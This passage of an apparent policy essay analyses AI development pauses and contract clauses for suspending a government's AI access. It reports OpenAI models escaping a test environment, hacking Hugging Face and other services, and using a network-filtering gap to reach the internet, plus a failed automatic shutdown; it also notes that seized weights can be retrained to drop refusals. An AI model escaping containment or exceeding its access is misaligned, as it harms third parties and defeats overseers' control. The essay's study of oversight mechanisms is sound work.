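Each developer does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause (60 each) to a race (0 each). An exception that applies when rivals continue lets a developer avoid the −60 from pausing alone, but leaves the incentive to continue while the other pauses, which yields 140. A fine of 90 on any developer that continued would change the second row to 50 and −90, and both would then pause.

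Only a government could impose such a fine. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI has called for common international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". A private agreement has its own legal risks. Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

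### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause that followed, which OpenAI announced on 18 August. A second pause began in September, when another model got onto the internet.

| | Announced 18 August 2026 | 20 September to 1 October 2026 |
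|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity | A research model used a gap in network filtering to reach a public chatbot |
| Condition written beforehand | For Astra, yes; for the attack, no published rule | No published rule, but OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model had no live internet access |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
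| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models |
| What restarted work | Stronger security in research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI's checks that it had closed the gap, and further attempts to break the system |
| What followed | Stricter isolation, and a rule to pause if staff cannot clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | No live internet in training, safety reviews between stages, and a central halt |

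Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Condon dates the first halt to July. OpenAI stopped some work straight after the attack, including runs in which models could execute code, so the two dates probably refer to different steps.

Astra is the only case in which a threshold worked roughly as scaling policies are meant to work. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, which was a failure of containment that the framework's capability thresholds did not address. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that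 went beyond the framework. OpenAI gave both the possible Critical capability and the attack as reasons for its two-week pause, so there is no way to tell how much of the pause it would have ordered under the written rule alone.

OpenAI's explanation of the second pause suggests that a condition for pausing can also be tied to an assumption in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company saying that its case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". When that assumption proved false, the case no longer supported continuing. No one had to decide how dangerous the model was, only whether it had reached the internet. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers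 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration.

OpenAI also chose when to resume. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again. It did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run instead. It had stopped the affected run on 20 September and decided on the wider pause afterwards. The public learned of the wider pause on 25 September.

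### The halt that failed

OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes of the September escape, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff were about two hours over the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced the month before.

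OpenAI has since described a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research workload in which a model produces output. It also stops the models if the system itself fails, much as the Iran snapback restored sanctions in the absence of a decision. The 35 seconds start only with the decision, and in September the alert and the acknowledgement had already taken 18 minutes. The system now pauses work automatically when a model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The slowest part of the sequence therefore no longer depends on a person, as long as the monitor detects the escape.

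According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and it does not intend to pass this on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI therefore stopped work while a competitor carried on, a step Anthropic's executive had said made little sense.

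OpenAI stopped for about two weeks each time, though, and to repair faults that its engineers could identify. A US Senate investigation and a series of embarrassing disclosures also gave it reasons to show that it was acting. Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause of unknown length, until someone invented new safeguards. OpenAI's short pauses are little evidence of whether it would stop for a year. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

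### Testing a model and watching a ministry

A developer that applies a scaling policy can lose business by acting on its own finding, just as a provider can when it suspends a government. But the developer can get its evidence much more easily. OpenAI can give Astra a thousand hacking tasks, count how many it completes, and repeat the test next month. It cannot test an interior ministry this way, and if the ministry runs the model on its own network, the provider may never see any prompts.

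Model testing is still less exact than it sounds. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted because they could not rule out a dangerous capability, although they had not confirmed one. This cautious standard suits models, because the developer can run further tests to settle the doubt and bears most of the burden of a false alarm. It would be a bad standard for customers. A provider can never rule out misuse on a closed network, so every intelligence agency would be liable to suspension from the first day. The fear of arbitrary shutdown would then be justified, and an agency would gain little by behaving well.

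When a company pauses training, rivals gain ground, but existing customers keep the service they already have. Suspending a state's access may bring both lost business and retaliation, such as blacklisting, which a model under test has no means of doing.

The clauses about rivals would weaken a customer contract more than a scaling policy. Amazon and Google were ready to take work that Microsoft had cut off in Israel, and several companies accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic refused. If a provider could waive a trigger whenever a competitor would serve the customer without one, it could waive the trigger in nearly every case that mattered. The reasoning behind the exception also applies poorly to customer contracts. A scaling policy aims to reduce the total danger in the world, so what others do affects whether a safeguard is worth having. A ban on tracking dissidents is partly meant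 to keep the provider from taking part, and that reason holds even if a rival is willing to help.

### Who can change the rule

Anthropic and OpenAI can both amend their own policies. The need for board approval slowed Anthropic a little, but the board has a duty to the same company the policy restrains. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that take years to change, but Anthropic changed its policy three times in the three months after version 3.0.

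These voluntary frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may still change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid a fine for breaking a commitment by removing it first and explaining why. Even the maximum fine per violation is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

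Companies can also choose which promises regulators see. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond those duties. Regulators would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

Unlike a scaling policy, a customer contract normally cannot be changed by one side alone. Requiring both sides' consent protects the customer from new restrictions, but it does little for the people a suspension trigger is meant to protect, because the customer would usually be glad to see the trigger weakened. OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened their surveillance clause within days and could loosen it just as quickly. To protect those people, changes would also need approval from someone whom neither the provider nor the customer can replace.

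## A model suspension clause, tested against three kinds of pressure

The model clause below, written for a hypothetical sale, leaves findings to a standing panel that neither the provider nor the customer can replace alone.

Existing law provides few models for a suspension clause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The US State Department's 2020 guidance for companies that sell surveillance tools abroad is a closer precedent. It recommends hosted access instead of on-site copies and a right to end access for misuse, as summarised in Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020).

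### The sale

A provider sells a hosted model to the interior ministry of a foreign country that has an elected parliament and working courts. The ministry pays $100 million a year. Four units use the model, each through its own account: the civil registry, the visa office, the emergency call centre and the public-order directorate. The separate accounts avoid the problem of the F-35 spares pool. The national police also buy a copy of the model through a local contractor and run it on their own network, outside the provider's control.

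The clause must also bind the contractor because, as Tillipman warns, the developer's own agreement may not settle how the police use the model. The US government's new AI clause already protects the customer this way. It passes down to subcontractors and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The model contract adopts both terms, with reports going to the panel.

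The clause must also state the right to suspend explicitly, because the ministry's procurement law, like America's, may otherwise require a supplier to keep providing access during a dispute.

### Forbidden acts

> 1. No unit may connect the model to a database of phone locations, intercepted messages or face images unless Annex A lists that database.
> 2. The public-order directorate and the police may not submit records on more than 500 named people in a day without giving the number of a judge's order.
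> 3. No unit may share its account with outsiders, or switch off, alter or delete the usage log.
> 4. The panel may suspend the directorate and the police if anyone closes parliament or the constitutional court by force, or detains a quarter of the members of either.

Unlike the Italian committee that examined Paragon's contract, the panel does not need to judge anyone's purpose, because each of these events appears in a log or in the public record. The fourth item follows *AI-enabled coups*, a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people might use AI to seize power. The study recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into their terms for government contracts.

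The directorate could evade rules this precise by pasting phone records into ordinary documents and submitting 400 names a day, or 146,000 a year. The rules could also catch legitimate work, such as a search for a kidnapped child that needs a database nobody thought to list. The clause's emergency exception handles such cases, but its evidence rules only partly address evasion.

### Evidence

| What the provider has | What it permits |
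|---|---|
| A complaint or press report alone | A written question, which the ministry must answer within ten days |
| A log entry showing a forbidden act | An immediate block on that connection, and referral to the panel |
| Two independent indirect signs, such as a usage pattern and an insider's document | The same |
| No answer within ten days | The panel may treat the silence as evidence against the unit |
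| A panel finding | The steps set out below |

Under the State Department's stricter guidance, sellers should disable a product remotely, or limit updates and support, when they receive a credible and significant complaint, and keep it that way until they have investigated. That may suit spyware, but if the same rule applied to a whole ministry, one plausible but false complaint could shut down the emergency call centre. The clause therefore blocks only the suspect connection and requires a second sign. The two signs must come from separate sources, a condition that the evidence on Unit 8200 may not have met.

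The ministry may have an innocent reason for staying silent, so it can answer privately to a panel member with a security clearance. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which independent, security-cleared bodies would check whether contractual safeguards work in classified deployments.

### The panel and its deadline

> The panel has five named members. The provider and the ministry appoint two each for four years, and those four choose the chair. Three members can decide a case. Members serve until a successor takes the seat. A named employee of the provider must refer evidence to the panel within three days. Any member may also open a case on a complaint from anyone. The panel decides within 21 days whether the act more likely happened than not. If it misses that deadline, the chair decides alone within a week. Either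 side may then appeal to an arbitrator, who rules within 30 days.

The model clause sets a deadline, which the American coup clause lacks. Its rule about successors prevents either side from leaving seats empty, as happened with the UN's panel on Iran.

Perez had two language models classify reports of AI causing harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents, but mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. Mass tracking is in the second group, so a panel with the authority to suspend access may matter more than a better technical means of doing so.

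Authority alone is not enough, though. Perez also describes a man caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which they were all allowed to press but none was responsible for pressing. The clause therefore makes one employee responsible for referring evidence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that any claim to control an AI system should come with a named decision-maker, a date, a measurable number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed in September 2026. The clause therefore has the provider test its block twice a year on a dummy account while an outside monitor watches.

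### The response

> In step 1, the provider blocks the forbidden connection. If the unit admits the act and removes the connection within 14 days, the case ends. In step 2, if the unit hid the act or continues it, the provider suspends the unit's account for at least six months, and the ministry forfeits a $60 million deposit. In step 3, if the ministry moves the work to another unit or destroys logs, the provider suspends every unit that took part.

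The Leahy law is the precedent for acting against one unit. The clause adds a deposit because suspending one unit hurts the ministry too little. In the opening example, the ministry stood to gain $50 million from tracking people and to lose $40 million if it lost only the offending use. Suppose that clear rules and good logs raise the chance of detection to 60%, and that the panel makes a finding in 90% of detected cases. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.9 × $40 million = $21.6 million, which is less than the gain, so the ministry still profits from tracking. With a $60 million deposit also at stake, the expected loss rises to 0.54 × $100 million = $54 million, and the ministry holds back.

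The margin is thin. If a ministry that keeps every rule still faces a 5% chance of a wrongful step 2, breaking the rules adds only 49 percentage points to its risk. The expected loss from tracking then drops to 49, which is less than the ministry gains from it, so the panel has to keep that error rate below 4%.

A forfeited deposit goes to a fund for the people the ministry tracked, because a provider that kept the money would profit from findings against the ministry. The fund also gives those people a remedy. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, criticises "governance by procurement" for leaving the people it affects without one.

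### Wind-down

> A block takes effect at once, unless the ministry's duty officer declares a live operation with a risk to life. The officer needs nobody's permission to do this, and the declaration delays the block for up to 72 hours. The panel reviews the log afterwards. A suspended unit keeps its permitted uses for 30 days, but the civil registry and the emergency call centre keep theirs for 180 days, whatever the finding. Every unit may download its data at any time. The provider may not replace the ministry's version of the model during a dispute.

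The duty officer reports afterwards because asking first would bring back the exceptions by telephone that caused trouble in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. The ministry could abuse the rule by declaring an operation every three days, so a false declaration counts as hiding the act and leads to step 2. Even if the ministry is honest, a directorate that has been hunting dissidents can go on for 30 days translating documents that may help it.

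Customers have reason to insist on terms like these. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) records the French president's warning, after the American order of June 2026, that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. *Government Meets AI* (2026), from the law firm CMS, advises organisations to write transition arrangements into their contracts and to check how far critical work depends on one supplier. The rule on versions reflects public-sector guidance, cited in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), that stresses version control and the right to return to an earlier model. Will reported that suppliers must tell American agencies within seven days if a material change weakens a model's guardrails or degrades its performance.

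If the provider's home government orders a suspension, the contract can only require the provider to pass the order on to the ministry at once and to release the ministry's data if the order allows.

### Restoration and publication

> A suspended unit regains access once the monitor confirms that it has removed the connection and deleted the profiles it made, and that the officer who ordered the act no longer has an account. The panel rules within 14 days of a request. If it misses that deadline, access returns. The panel publishes each finding within seven days, naming the unit, the act and the step taken. Each year it publishes the number of complaints, findings, suspensions, emergency declarations and waivers, even if a number is zero.

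These terms fill the gap that Cellebrite left in Serbia. At this stage, a missed deadline favours the customer by default, so the provider's appointees have no reason to stall. The ministry's two appointees can't stall either, because three votes are enough for a decision.

Secrecy will be the hard part of the negotiation. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule that a police service could probably accept. An organisation may withhold details for a stated reason and period, but never the fact that a record exists. The annual count of waivers is based on a Toda Peace Institute proposal that AI developers with government contracts report which provisions they have waived. NSO Group's latest report left out its count of terminated clients, so the contract has to specify which figures must be published. Publication also puts some pressure on the ministry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues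 that a government which codifies and publishes rules for its own AI use faces small but real consequences if it later breaks them.

### Devices that bind the provider

A finding obliges the provider to act, but the provider will still weigh its losses. If it suspends the directorate's access, it loses 10 in revenue and has a 5% chance of losing another 1,000 to retaliation, an expected loss of 60. If it ignores the finding, it loses 50 in reputation, or perhaps only 10.

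Money in escrow, held by a neutral party, changes this most directly. The provider places a bond of 100 with a bank in a third country. If the provider fails to carry out a finding within 48 hours of its due date, the bank pays the bond to twenty named charities, too many for the ministry to buy off quietly. Backing down now costs the provider at least 110, so it acts as long as the chance of retaliation is below 10%. At 4% interest, the bond costs it about 4 a year. The same account pays the ministry 40 if the arbitrator finds a suspension unjustified. Project Nimbus reportedly uses penalties for the opposite purpose, to deter suspensions.

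Requiring four-fifths of the provider's directors to approve any waiver of a finding would slow the provider in giving in to pressure. The record would name the directors who voted for the waiver, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for anyone who overrides a warning. But a threat that frightens one director will probably frighten the rest, and the need for board approval did not preserve Anthropic's promise to pause.

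Outside monitors make it harder for the provider to ignore what it sees. The Pentagon's arms-sales agency, DSCA, uses its Golden Sentry programme to verify whether foreign recipients use American arms on the agreed terms. A private monitor that depends on the provider for its fees has reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives. In the example, both sides pay into the escrow account, which pays the monitor, and neither side can dismiss the monitor alone.

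If a licence expires unless renewed, the service ends when the provider does nothing. The State Department's guidance recommends licence keys that need periodic renewal rather than permanent activation, with a new human rights review before each renewal. A powerful customer may still get its key reissued, as the Saudi renewal of Pegasus showed.

Providers could also adopt shared terms, so that a suspended ministry would face the same clause from every provider. Competition law makes this risky, since an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer can look like an illegal boycott. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that researchers who want to draw red lines together could avoid this problem by making individual pledges. Companies could likewise each adopt a clause that somebody else has published, but a court might still infer an agreement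 if they all did so in the same week.

A statute would avoid that difficulty. The provider's home country could require the clause in every sale of AI to a foreign police force and fine providers that ignore findings. Forethought thinks rules on governments' own use of AI are achievable in the United States, because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and proposes that the rules require comprehensive logs and automatic alerts to a court or committee. A law on exports would be harder to pass, and ministers could exempt a favoured ally.

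### The ministry withholds evidence

Suppose the log shows the directorate using the model in an unusual way and the ministry refuses to explain. If the panel could then make a finding only 40% of the time, the ministry's expected loss would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 24, and the ministry would still gain from tracking. Counting silence as evidence brings that rate back to 90% and the expected loss to 54, so this part of the clause deters tracking on the hosted service.

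The clause depends on the log existing. Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps nothing the customer sends. Under the model contract, the log therefore records connections, the number of named people and the numbers of judges' orders, but no text. This is enough to prove the first three forbidden acts without reading the ministry's files.

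The clause works less well when the directorate disguises its use. If the directorate splits its phone records among several units or feeds them in as ordinary documents, the count of names may never reach 500. If these tricks halve the chance of detection to 30%, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27. The provider would then depend on insiders and outside researchers, who exposed most of the misuse in the spyware cases. The State Department's guidance recommends anonymous reporting channels and protection for people who use them. The model clause also lets them report directly to the panel, since the provider might prefer not to know about misuse.

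### The ministry threatens retaliation

Next, the panel makes a finding, and the minister tells the provider that it will lose every public contract in the country if it suspends the directorate. The chance of retaliation rises from 5% to 30%. Suspension now has an expected cost of 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 310, while backing down costs at most 150, including the bond, so the provider backs down.

Most of the clause still works. The panel has made its finding, three members can publish it without the ministry's appointees, and the charities receive 100. The ministry continues to track people, but its parliament, its press and the provider's other customers know about it. A larger bond would change the outcome only if it exceeded 260, which is more than two and a half years of revenue from the contract. Few providers would lock up that much for one customer.

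Limiting the retaliation is cheaper. If the blacklist could cover only the ministry's own contracts and cost the provider 250, suspending would cost 10 + 0.3 × 250 = 85, and the provider would suspend. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) stresses the steps that American law requires before an exclusion, such as notice, a chance to respond and a search for milder measures. The ministry could agree by contract to follow the same steps, with the deposit at stake. This protection is limited, because the appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion despite those requirements.

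Retaliation may also fade. Wilkinson reported one sign of this, an expanded civilian deal between the American government and Anthropic. But a court had struck down the wider order by then, and the Pentagon's exclusion remained in force, so a provider should not count on retaliation ending quickly.

The minister might instead order the provider to keep supplying the directorate. If the servers are in a third country, the ministry has no power over them, though it does have power over the provider's local staff. If they are in the ministry's own territory, officials could seize the data centre and take control of the service. The wind-down makes compulsion harder to justify, because it keeps emergency calls running for 180 days.

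### The ministry moves to a rival or an open-weight model

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five AI providers and found that only two prohibit uses such as surveillance, law enforcement and censorship. Suppose one of the other three offers the directorate an equally good model, and switching to it costs 10. Losing the account then costs the ministry 10 instead of 40, so its expected loss falls to 0.54 × (10 + 60) = 37.8, which makes tracking worthwhile again.

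The deposit is the only penalty in the clause that keeps its full value, because a rival provider can't refund it. Raising it to about 83 would restore deterrence, but a ministry with a choice of providers may refuse to sign any contract that requires one. Shared terms or a statute would work better. If every available provider had the same clause, the ministry would gain nothing by switching, and the expected loss would return to 54.

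Neither device works on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Most of these models have licence conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that a breach leads to termination of the licence for Meta's Llama 4 and to restrictions on use for Google's Gemma and for DeepSeek, whose licence also restricts military uses. But a ministry that already has the files can ignore a notice of termination or restriction.

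Governments can also build their own systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that the Israeli military developed Lavender, its targeting system, in-house. No supplier was therefore in a position to stop its use. The system has allegedly gone out of use, partly because of international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this.

If the customer has good alternatives, the clause can end the provider's part in the tracking and put it on record, but it probably can't stop the tracking.

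### The copy on the police network

The devices that push the provider to act are of little use when it has nothing to switch off.

| Part or device | Hosted service | Police copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage log | The provider holds it | The police hold it |
| Block and suspension | Work within minutes | No effect |
| Bond and board vote | Push the provider to suspend | Can only push it to withhold the next key or update |
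| Outside monitor | Reads the log directly | Reads it only if the police open the door |
| Shared terms and statute | Bind the next supplier too | No effect on a copy already delivered |
| Lapse | Ends the service | Ends the copy's use, if the lock holds |
| Contract | Supports a claim against the ministry | Supports a claim against the police and the contractor |

Suppose the police would gain 20 from misuse and lose 100 if the copy stopped working. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is 10, so they cheat. Now suppose the copy needs a new key every 90 days, and the provider issues one only after the monitor has read the log. If the police refuse to let the monitor read it, they lose 100 for certain. If they open the log, the chance of detection rises to, say, 50%, and the expected loss is 50. Both losses exceed the gain of 20. The provider doesn't need to catch the police misusing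 the copy to withhold the key, because a refusal is easy to see.

All of this assumes that the police can't break the lock. They own the machines, and a good engineer may be able to copy the weights while the model is running and use them without a key. In a lapse, the police would then lose only updates and support. If those are worth 15, the police would still come out ahead by refusing the monitor, because they would gain 20. The copy would keep rules trained into the model, such as a refusal to help with a coup, but anyone with the weights can retrain it.

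Galbraith and Weinberg (2025) describe an American export rule under which a key that renews a software licence needs the same authorisation as the software itself. If the rule applied to the keys for an American provider's model, the US government could stop the police copy by withholding an export licence, even if the police had done nothing wrong. A careful police force would therefore want permanent keys, which would remove the provider's strongest control over the copy.

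That leaves the contract with the contractor, which has property, other customers and local staff within a court's reach. The contractor can post its own bond, which it forfeits if it conceals a violation. But it depends on the police for work, so it has a strong reason to report violations late.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The strongest objection is that the provider and the panel lack democratic authority. The ministry answers to a parliament, courts and voters, but the provider answers to shareholders in another country, and no citizen elected the panel's five members. If parliament has authorised the police to track phones, it seems wrong for a foreign company to punish them for it.

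The Pentagon made much the same argument against Anthropic, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats it as central to their dispute. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* adds the practical worry that a state that builds on one outside model depends on its supplier's continued approval. Tillipman's case against settling such questions by contract also applies to the model clause, since two parties would negotiate it, probably in private, and could renegotiate it.

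Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, accept that the objection sounds reasonable and give three replies. First, national law may fall short of international human rights law, and they cite the American statute that lets agencies collect large amounts of citizens' data without a warrant while monitoring foreigners abroad. Second, governments may show that they don't intend to follow their own law. Third, a provider that concedes "all lawful use" to one government will find it harder to resist the next, whose laws may be worse.

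The first reply is weakest in a democracy, because someone has to say what human rights law requires, and a company is not an obvious choice. The second is stronger, but it needs evidence about a particular government. The third matters most for a provider that sells to many countries. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that Russia exempts its Sfera system from any legal oversight for biometric systems, so a standard of lawfulness would not restrain its use.

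A further reply is that the ministry agreed to the clause and remains free to buy elsewhere, so the company is only declining to help track phones. This reply holds only while alternatives exist. If one provider had the only adequate model, its clause would be a much better deterrent, but it would also look much more like a private veto over public policy. The third test found the clause weak when the ministry had alternatives, which is also when the clause is easiest to justify.

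The clause can answer part of the objection by separating suspension from departure. Suppose parliament passes a public law that expressly permits one of the forbidden acts, and the country's highest court upholds it. The panel could then no longer find a breach, and service would continue. A provider that could not accept the law could leave at the end of the term, after the full wind-down, but it could not use suspension to punish a legislature for disagreeing. This would harm the people being tracked, because the provider's model would keep helping the police until the contract ended.

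That concession relies on the approval of a parliament or court, so it can't apply to the fourth item on the list of forbidden acts, which takes effect when somebody has closed that parliament or court. Forethought notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and worries that AI systems that replace such people would not refuse. After a coup, the elected government is no longer the customer, so suspending the police's AI access doesn't reduce voters' authority.
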